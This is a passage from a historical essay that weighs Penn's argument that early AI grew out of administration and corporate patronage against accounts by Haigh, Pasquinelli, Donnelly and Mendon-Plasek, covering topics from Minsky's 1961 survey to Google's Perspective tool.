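Penn can still say that AI got a better kind of support, because a laboratory with its own students and computer offers more than a research grant. But *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, points to a rival explanation. It describes AI growing up inside computer science, a discipline that universities were then creating. Carnegie and Stanford both set up computer science departments in 1965, with AI researchers already in place. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon were four of the eleven men who received the Turing Award,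 the discipline's highest honour, in the award's first decade. Newell thought his rivals had simply landed elsewhere: "the continuous-system folks ended up in electrical-engineering departments".

The two explanations overlap, since the new departments needed expensive computers and companies like IBM helped to provide them. Newell and Simon were based in Carnegie's business school, which also fits Penn's argument. This evidence suggests that corporate support helped AI enter the universities, but it is hard to say whether AI would have failed without it, because computer science was arriving there anyway.

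### From "memory" to "intelligence"

In a 1953 book on digital calculators, Kathleen and Andrew Booth apologised for using the word "memory" about a machine, explaining that the terminology had "not yet stabilized". Minsky put quotation marks around "learning" in his 1954 doctoral thesis on neural networks. Shannon rejected "intelligence" as a description of the papers he and McCarthy were collecting, and the volume came out in 1956 as *Automata Studies*.

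McCarthy used the word for his workshop instead. It appealed to him partly because it committed him to neither automata theory, which he found narrow, nor cybernetics, with its emphasis on analogue feedback. It also spared him from accepting Wiener as a guru or arguing with him. The Communications of the ACM column calls the name a "brand" that helped researchers at a few elite institutions win support. McCarthy's reasons are compatible with the name's usefulness as a brand, but avoiding Wiener is a different motive from hiding IBM's involvement.

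Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing" and resisted the new name in the 1950s, arguing that their results at RAND had given substance to Minsky and McCarthy's abstract theories. By the end of the decade they were using both names, along with "heuristic programming". Penn finds no clear reason for the change except that "AI" had caught on at MIT and elsewhere.

Penn takes the changes in vocabulary as a slide from metaphor to something like literal description. The slide began before AI for "memory", a word John von Neumann used in his 1945 design for a computer. He also called the design's logical elements "neurons", after McCulloch and Pitts. Penn also says that the quotation marks around "learning" had gone by the late 1950s, which isn't quite right. Minsky still used them when he wrote of "learning" systems in his 1961 paper, though he left them off in his headings.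 He declined to define the word because people used it for too many things.

The founders did become less careful. But a reader would have learned no more about the Air Force from the name "complex information processing" than from "artificial intelligence". The new name made a theorem-proving program sound closer to a mind.

### "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence"

Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard at the time of the workshop and had worked mostly on making neural networks learn. He later said that Ray Solomonoff's ideas about symbols and induction "completely replaced my older approach". Melanie Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, describes the paper he published five years after the workshop as "a status report for the field, four years in".

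Minsky divided the field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Search comes first because there are usually far too many possibilities to try them all, about 10¹²⁰ for chess. Pattern recognition helps a program apply each method only where it suits, and learning uses past experience to direct the search. Planning reduces the number of trials the most. If every step offers ten choices, a solution 20 steps long takes up to 10²⁰ trials. With four intermediate goals, the program has five searches of four steps each, or up to 5 × 10⁴ trials. Induction is the discovery of general rules from particular cases.

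Minsky drew openly on cybernetics. He cited Wiener on feedback when he explained hill-climbing, in which a machine makes small changes to its settings and keeps those that improve the result. He called a 1947 paper by Pitts and McCulloch on recognising shapes "pioneering", and praised W. Ross Ashby's discussion of search while doubting his main idea. He also defended describing machines as having purposes, a favourite theme of the cyberneticians. But he thought hill-climbing too weak for really difficult problems, so cybernetics supplied parts of his approach more than its overall plan.

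In the abstract of *Inventing Intelligence*, Penn claims that Minsky's paper both consolidated and obscured the field's entanglements. He is plainly right that it consolidated them, since Minsky brought scattered work into one scheme and cited 95 items. Minsky told Web of Stories that the paper made the field look "pretty serious because it had 300 references", but he was probably thinking of the longer bibliography he published separately that year.

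The second half is harder to reconcile with the text. On the first page Minsky named the Army, Navy and Air Force as supporters of his work and gave a contract number. He called the Logic Theory Machine a landmark in "modern automatic programming" as well as in heuristics. He cited and argued with Hayek's *The Sensory Order*, and cited an article on industrial organisation from the journal *Management Science*. By intelligence he meant little more than performances "which we happen to respect, but do not understand", so he was not using the idea to make the work sound grander.

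Minsky left out Simon's earlier career. He cited Newell, Shaw and Simon repeatedly but never *Administrative Behavior*, though he often used administrative terms himself. Programs have an "administrative structure", choosing which subproblem to work on is an "administrative problem", and low-level routines are "merely carrying out the dictates of their superiors". This language could be a trace of Simon's theory of organisations or just an ordinary joke about bosses, and a reader can't tell which from the paper. Penn could also say that Minsky acknowledged his sponsors without explaining what they wanted from the research.

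Minsky was much more deliberate in separating AI from neural networks. He thought their motives and methods were so different that leaving out most of the work on networks was "not too serious". He expected that brain-like systems would "never threaten to compete with their more deliberately designed contemporaries". This forecast was badly wrong, and in 1961 it steered readers away from the branch of the field that drew most on the brain.

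## What Penn and other historians have made of the argument

Penn put the argument to a general audience in his *Economist* essay of November 2018. He described how Simon had made a computer "think like a corporation", and wrote that "the tradition lives on". He argued that many current AI systems resemble "the less imaginative minds of bureaucratic institutions" more than they resemble people, and that their designers often give up originality, ambition and morals in pursuit of superhuman scale, speed and accuracy.

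### From Simon's program to present systems

Penn takes his main worry about such systems from David Runciman, a political scientist at Cambridge. Runciman calls corporations another kind of artificial thinking machine, because people design them to make their own decisions, and he thinks nobody ever really learned to control them. Penn's example is the BP oil spill of 2010, which killed 11 people and for which no one went to jail. He fears that organisations will use AI in the same way, to make decisions that nobody has to answer for.

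That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on Simon's influence. If a bank's software refuses loans and nobody at the bank will take responsibility, the customer has the same problem whether the software's ideas came from a theory of administration or a study of frogs' eyes.

A technology's origin does not fix its later character. Chemists inherited much of their equipment from alchemists but gave up trying to make gold. To link the AI of 1956 to that of 2018, Penn needs something that lasted, such as a method that researchers kept using, and he doesn't name one in the essay. By 2018 the best-known AI systems were neural networks. Thomas Haigh, the historian who wrote the Communications of the ACM column on AI and computer science, calls them "a profound break" with the approaches behind earlier waves of enthusiasm. Neural networks owe more to Rosenblatt's perceptron than to the Logic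 Theory Machine, and Penn doesn't mention Rosenblatt in the essay. In the thesis, he traces Rosenblatt's ideas to an economics of markets. So if AI systems inherited the character of their sources, neural networks should resemble markets, where nobody is in charge, rather than bureaucracies.

Penn's 2023 article supplies a counterexample to his own argument. It quotes the historian Colin Garvey, who describes Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, as "free from military influence and corporate profit motives". If Garvey is right, a large national AI programme could do without the field's original patrons within thirty years. The American response, a billion-dollar programme that ran from 1983 to 1993, served both defence and industry. The ties Penn describes may therefore be a feature of American AI more than of AI in general.

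Penn seems to have seen the difficulty. In the last paragraph of the essay he grants that modern AI "can do more than mirror the organisational dogma that characterised its birth". His remaining claim is that the AI systems of 2018 resembled bureaucracies, which anyone can check by examining the systems. Where the resemblance holds, the fact that large organisations pay for these systems and set their targets explains it more simply than Simon's reading in the 1940s does.

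### Minds as unclaimed land

In 2023 Penn turned from bureaucracy to colonialism. European empires used the legal idea of *terra nullius*, Latin for "land that belongs to no one", to justify taking land from Indigenous peoples. They treated land as unowned if the people living there did not cultivate it or claim it in ways that Europeans recognised. Penn coined *animo nullius*, which he translates as "no persons' mind", for a similar treatment of minds.

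The argument is roughly that AI's founders described the mind as one universal thing that mathematics could capture, much as Newton captured gravity. Nobody owns gravity, so if a program that writes sentences has captured something about the mind in general, its maker has made a discovery, and the people whose sentences went into it have little to complain about. But if the founders were modelling particular social arrangements, and companies now process particular people's writing, "discovery" is the wrong word for what the companies are doing.

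Penn's most direct evidence that companies use AI's scientific pedigree in this way is a lawsuit that Sarah Silverman and two other authors brought against OpenAI in July 2023. They argued that a language model's output depends entirely on its training material. OpenAI's lawyers replied that ChatGPT's abilities reflected "a legitimate scientific advancement" in a field that seeks to "simulate human reasoning and inference". This looks like an appeal to pedigree, but the lawyers began the sentence with "As Plaintiffs acknowledge" and were apparently quoting the plaintiffs' own complaint. Both sides, then, accepted the description of AI as a simulation of reasoning. This shows how ordinary the description had become, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI was using it to disguise anything.

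Penn also tries to explain why the description is worth money. He draws on Kean Birch, who studies how companies turn knowledge into assets. A shop that sells a coat can't control how the buyer wears it, but a company that sells music or data can keep controlling the copies and whatever people make from them. Such assets need continual upkeep, and Penn thinks the prestige of words like "intelligence" is part of it. He also cites Yarden Katz's argument that in the 2010s "AI" was largely a euphemism for private cloud computing, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft were then selling to hospitals, universities and governments.

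The analogy with land is weakest on property, because an author whose book a company copies still has the book, though perhaps fewer readers, while a family whose land settlers take no longer has the land. Penn, drawing on Birch, notes a related difference, which is that ownership of a trained model rests mainly on contracts and not on property rights. It is also unclear how much the history matters to the dispute, since the writers suing OpenAI would have had the same complaint if Rosenblatt had taken all his ideas from neurology.

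Most of this is new since the thesis. Penn took the opening sentences of the article's account of the 1950s almost unchanged from the abstract of *Inventing Intelligence*, but added the lawsuit, the cloud companies and the comparison with colonialism in 2023.

Penn connects the two periods with guesses, which he marks with "I speculate". He suggests that the founders' loose talk of minds lasted because a few laboratories had most of the money, because computers spread so quickly that the vocabulary became fixed before scholars could revise it, and because AI's methods resembled those of mainstream economics. The facts behind the first two guesses are solid enough, but the link from them to the way people talked is speculative. MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute received over 70 per cent of ARPA's AI money between 1970 and 1980, and the number of computers in the United States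 grew almost fourteenfold in the 1960s, to 75,000.

Penn also openly calls his colonial comparisons "conjectural parallels". In one, he compares governments' support for self-regulation by technology firms with the support the Massachusetts Bay Company once received. In another, he recalls how European traders used gifts and favours to draw Indigenous peoples into relations that ended in subjugation.

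Penn ends by telling historians that they are making a choice when they call AI primarily a science of the mind rather than "a science of operations and administration", and that this choice hides much of the field's past. Historians do have to choose what to emphasise, but Penn's own description is also a choice, and one choice can fit the evidence better than another.

### The Cambridge seminar and the "Management Age"

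Penn's article appeared in a special issue he helped to edit, published in 2023 in *BJHS Themes*, a journal of the British Society for the History of Science. The issue grew out of "Histories of Artificial Intelligence: A Genealogy of Power", a year-long seminar held at Cambridge in 2020–21 and funded by the Mellon Foundation. Its six organisers included Penn, Ali, and the historians Stephanie Dick and Matthew Jones. They chose four themes: the hidden human labour behind AI systems, how these systems shape users' behaviour, disingenuous rhetoric, and "cognitive injustice", the narrowing of what counts as knowledge at the expense of marginalised groups.

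In their introduction, Ali and colleagues place AI in a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s and has not ended. They point out that the verb "manage" entered English in the mid-sixteenth century. They had not expected management to matter so much, but their contributors kept returning to it in articles on subjects as different as India's biometric identity system, the scanning of cattle on their way to slaughter, and a program for predicting teenage pregnancies that an Argentinian province developed with Microsoft.

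One article in the issue supports Penn's link between AI and bureaucracy but weakens his link between AI and capitalism. Olessia Kirtchik describes how Soviet researchers from the 1970s redefined AI as a control system for complex problems that nobody could fully formalise. She places Soviet AI where controlling machines becomes "management of human societies". Penn traces AI to capitalism, but if AI was this close to administration in a socialist economy, then administration is a better candidate for what AI has in common everywhere.

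An account spanning five centuries also explains less than the thesis tries to. It covers colonial record-keeping as well as chatbots, so it can hardly explain why AI began in the United States in the 1950s. The editors may not mind, because they say they are asking which longer histories AI belongs to, not searching for its origins. Penn seems interested in both questions, having written a thesis about origins and then helped edit the issue.

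Penn was one of the issue's editors, so it cannot count as independent support for his argument. For example, the editors, including Penn, write that Harry Law's article on Bell Labs strongly reinforces the idea of *animo nullius*. Law shows that researchers there in the 1980s and 1990s used brain metaphors only loosely connected with their techniques, such as "optimal brain damage" for a way of managing the weights in a network. This is a good example for Penn's argument.

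### Citations of the thesis

Writers outside the seminar have mostly cited the thesis in passing. Haigh cites pages 186 to 190 in one note, on the significance of the long bibliography that Minsky compiled for a 1963 collection of AI papers. In *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli (2023) mentions Penn on two pages of his chapter on the perceptron, in a discussion of mental testing. Pasquinelli had ties to the seminar. He presented his ideas at its summer school and thanks Penn and the other organisers. Jones, who wrote *How Data Happened* with Chris Wiggins, was one of the organisers.

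Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron* (2025), a book about Rosenblatt made up partly of poems, does not list Penn in its bibliography. It does list Pasquinelli and an article by Orit Halpern on neural networks and neoliberalism, so Dobson and Mosteirin could have learned of the connection between Rosenblatt and free-market economics from sources other than Penn.

A published critique of the whole thesis is hard to find. Journals seldom review dissertations, so this doesn't mean that historians agree with Penn. Readers have to work out most of the disagreements from books and articles that were not written as replies to him.

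### Was AI's language a retreat?

Haigh's column differs from Penn's thesis on how the founders' talk of minds changed. Penn describes it as growing steadily more literal. Haigh starts a little earlier, with Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive whose book *Giant Brains* (1949) presented every computer as a thinking machine because it handles information and moves it from one part to another. Simon first learned about computers from this book. He later held that a computer thinks while it proves a theorem but not while it processes a payroll, which was a weaker claim than Berkeley's. Haigh calls this "a retreat". Whether the claims grew stronger or weaker seems to depend on where the historian starts, and Penn's thesis starts in 1952.

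Haigh also offers Penn some support. He thinks that the AI label often depended on where a researcher worked, which is close to Penn's view that historians could as well have classified AI under operations. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a route-finding method developed to steer a robot, and it became a standard part of AI. Edsger Dijkstra had already devised a closely related method with no connection to AI. Linear programming, a central technique of operations research, was never labelled AI either, though it too finds good solutions when there are far too many possibilities to check.

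### Workers, test scores and simplified people

Pasquinelli agrees with Penn that AI imitates social relations and not the brain, but he traces the intelligence in AI to the knowledge and cooperation of workers. He criticises histories "from above", which describe the techniques of control and treat the people under control as passive. He directs this criticism at critical studies of AI in general, not at Penn, but it applies to a thesis about four researchers and their patrons. In Simon's fire department, for example, Penn concentrates on the aims that come down from the chief, while Pasquinelli would presumably ask what the firefighters knew about fires.

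He suggests that Rosenblatt drew on mental testing, a source that is easier to defend than Hayek's economics. Psychologists who worked on mental tests treated a person's scores as a position in space. With two tests, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, each person is a dot on graph paper. With ten tests, the space has ten dimensions and can't be drawn, but the algebra is much the same. Rosenblatt treated images this way. The 400 photocells of his Mark I turned each image into a point in a 400-dimensional space, and the perceptron looked for a boundary between two classes of points.

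Pasquinelli calls this analogous to the method Charles Spearman used to measure "general intelligence", although Spearman was looking for a common factor behind the scores and Rosenblatt for a dividing line. Rosenblatt trained as a psychologist, and Dobson and Mosteirin's bibliography describes his 1956 dissertation as presenting a new technique for "multivariate analysis", the statistics of many measurements at once. His training makes a real influence likely. If so, the perceptron drew on a social science, as Penn argues, but on psychology more than economics.

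In *The Descent of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the historian Kevin Donnelly traces AI back four hundred years to René Descartes. He argues that AI became conceivable because scholars of human behaviour kept reducing people to simpler models, until a machine could imitate them. His examples include the statistical "average man" of the nineteenth century and the behaviourist psychology of the twentieth. Like Penn, he finds AI's past in the study of society, but he does not claim, as Penn does, that AI researchers knew about it. He thinks they probably did not consciously build on these theories, and suspects that their ignorance explains some of their successes and frustrations. His argument therefore doesn't depend on showing what AI researchers had read, which makes it safer than Penn's but much harder to test.

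Donnelly borrows from Stephanie Dick the view that AI belongs in the history of human intelligence, because ideas of what counts as intelligent keep changing. Advanced calculation, for instance, was once distinctive to scientists but became anonymous drudgery at about the time women took it over from men. On this view there is no need to choose between a science of mind and a science of administration, since reorganising work can change what people think a mind is. Dick also thinks that neural networks resemble the AI of the 1950s "in name only", which would make it harder to explain present systems by Simon's borrowings. She was one of Penn's co-editors, so this is more a disagreement among colleagues than an outside criticism.

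### Another ancestry for machine learning

Aaron Mendon-Plasek's work on pattern recognition poses the most serious difficulty for Penn's account of present systems. *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (2020) traces machine learning to attempts in the 1950s and 1960s to make machines recognise letters and other patterns. Mendon-Plasek contrasts this research with AI, which he says grew out of operations research and theorem proving. He therefore agrees with Penn about the origins of Simon's kind of AI, but gives a different origin for the systems now in use.

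In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of the Lincoln Laboratory were trying to get a computer to tell printed As from Os. The letters varied in size, angle and font, and the two men did not assume that all As shared a single feature. Their method was to try different sequences of operations on labelled images and keep the ones whose results separated the As from the Os. They wanted the machine to cope with letters that nobody had foreseen, which offices working by fixed rules tend to do badly.

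Some early researchers even hoped that learning machines would be original. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek's article in *BJHS Themes*, describes a 1949 report by the British physicist Donald MacKay. MacKay imagined a machine with enough random noise to produce "bright ideas", but not so much that it went mad. Warren Weaver, who later had doubts about the Dartmouth workshop, gave MacKay a Rockefeller scholarship to visit the United States, where he toured more than 120 laboratories. So a patron in Penn's story also funded research whose aim was nearly the opposite of the one Penn attributes to AI.

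Mendon-Plasek connects the 1950s with the present in a way that largely meets the objection about origins. His example is Perspective, a tool Google released in 2017 to spot abusive comments. Crowd workers rated more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments, and a neural network learned to reproduce their ratings. Users soon found that Perspective rated comments as more likely to be toxic if they contained words such as "gay" or "black", because those words were so common in the abusive examples. The developers added harmless comments containing the same words and retrained the network.

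Mendon-Plasek points out that the developers shared two of Selfridge's priorities: accounting for how the same word or mark can mean different things in different contexts, and making machines work on new examples. He also explains how these priorities survived. Researchers built them into supervised learning, the standard practice of training a machine on labelled examples. Penn has not yet traced a comparable line from *Administrative Behavior* to a system now in use.
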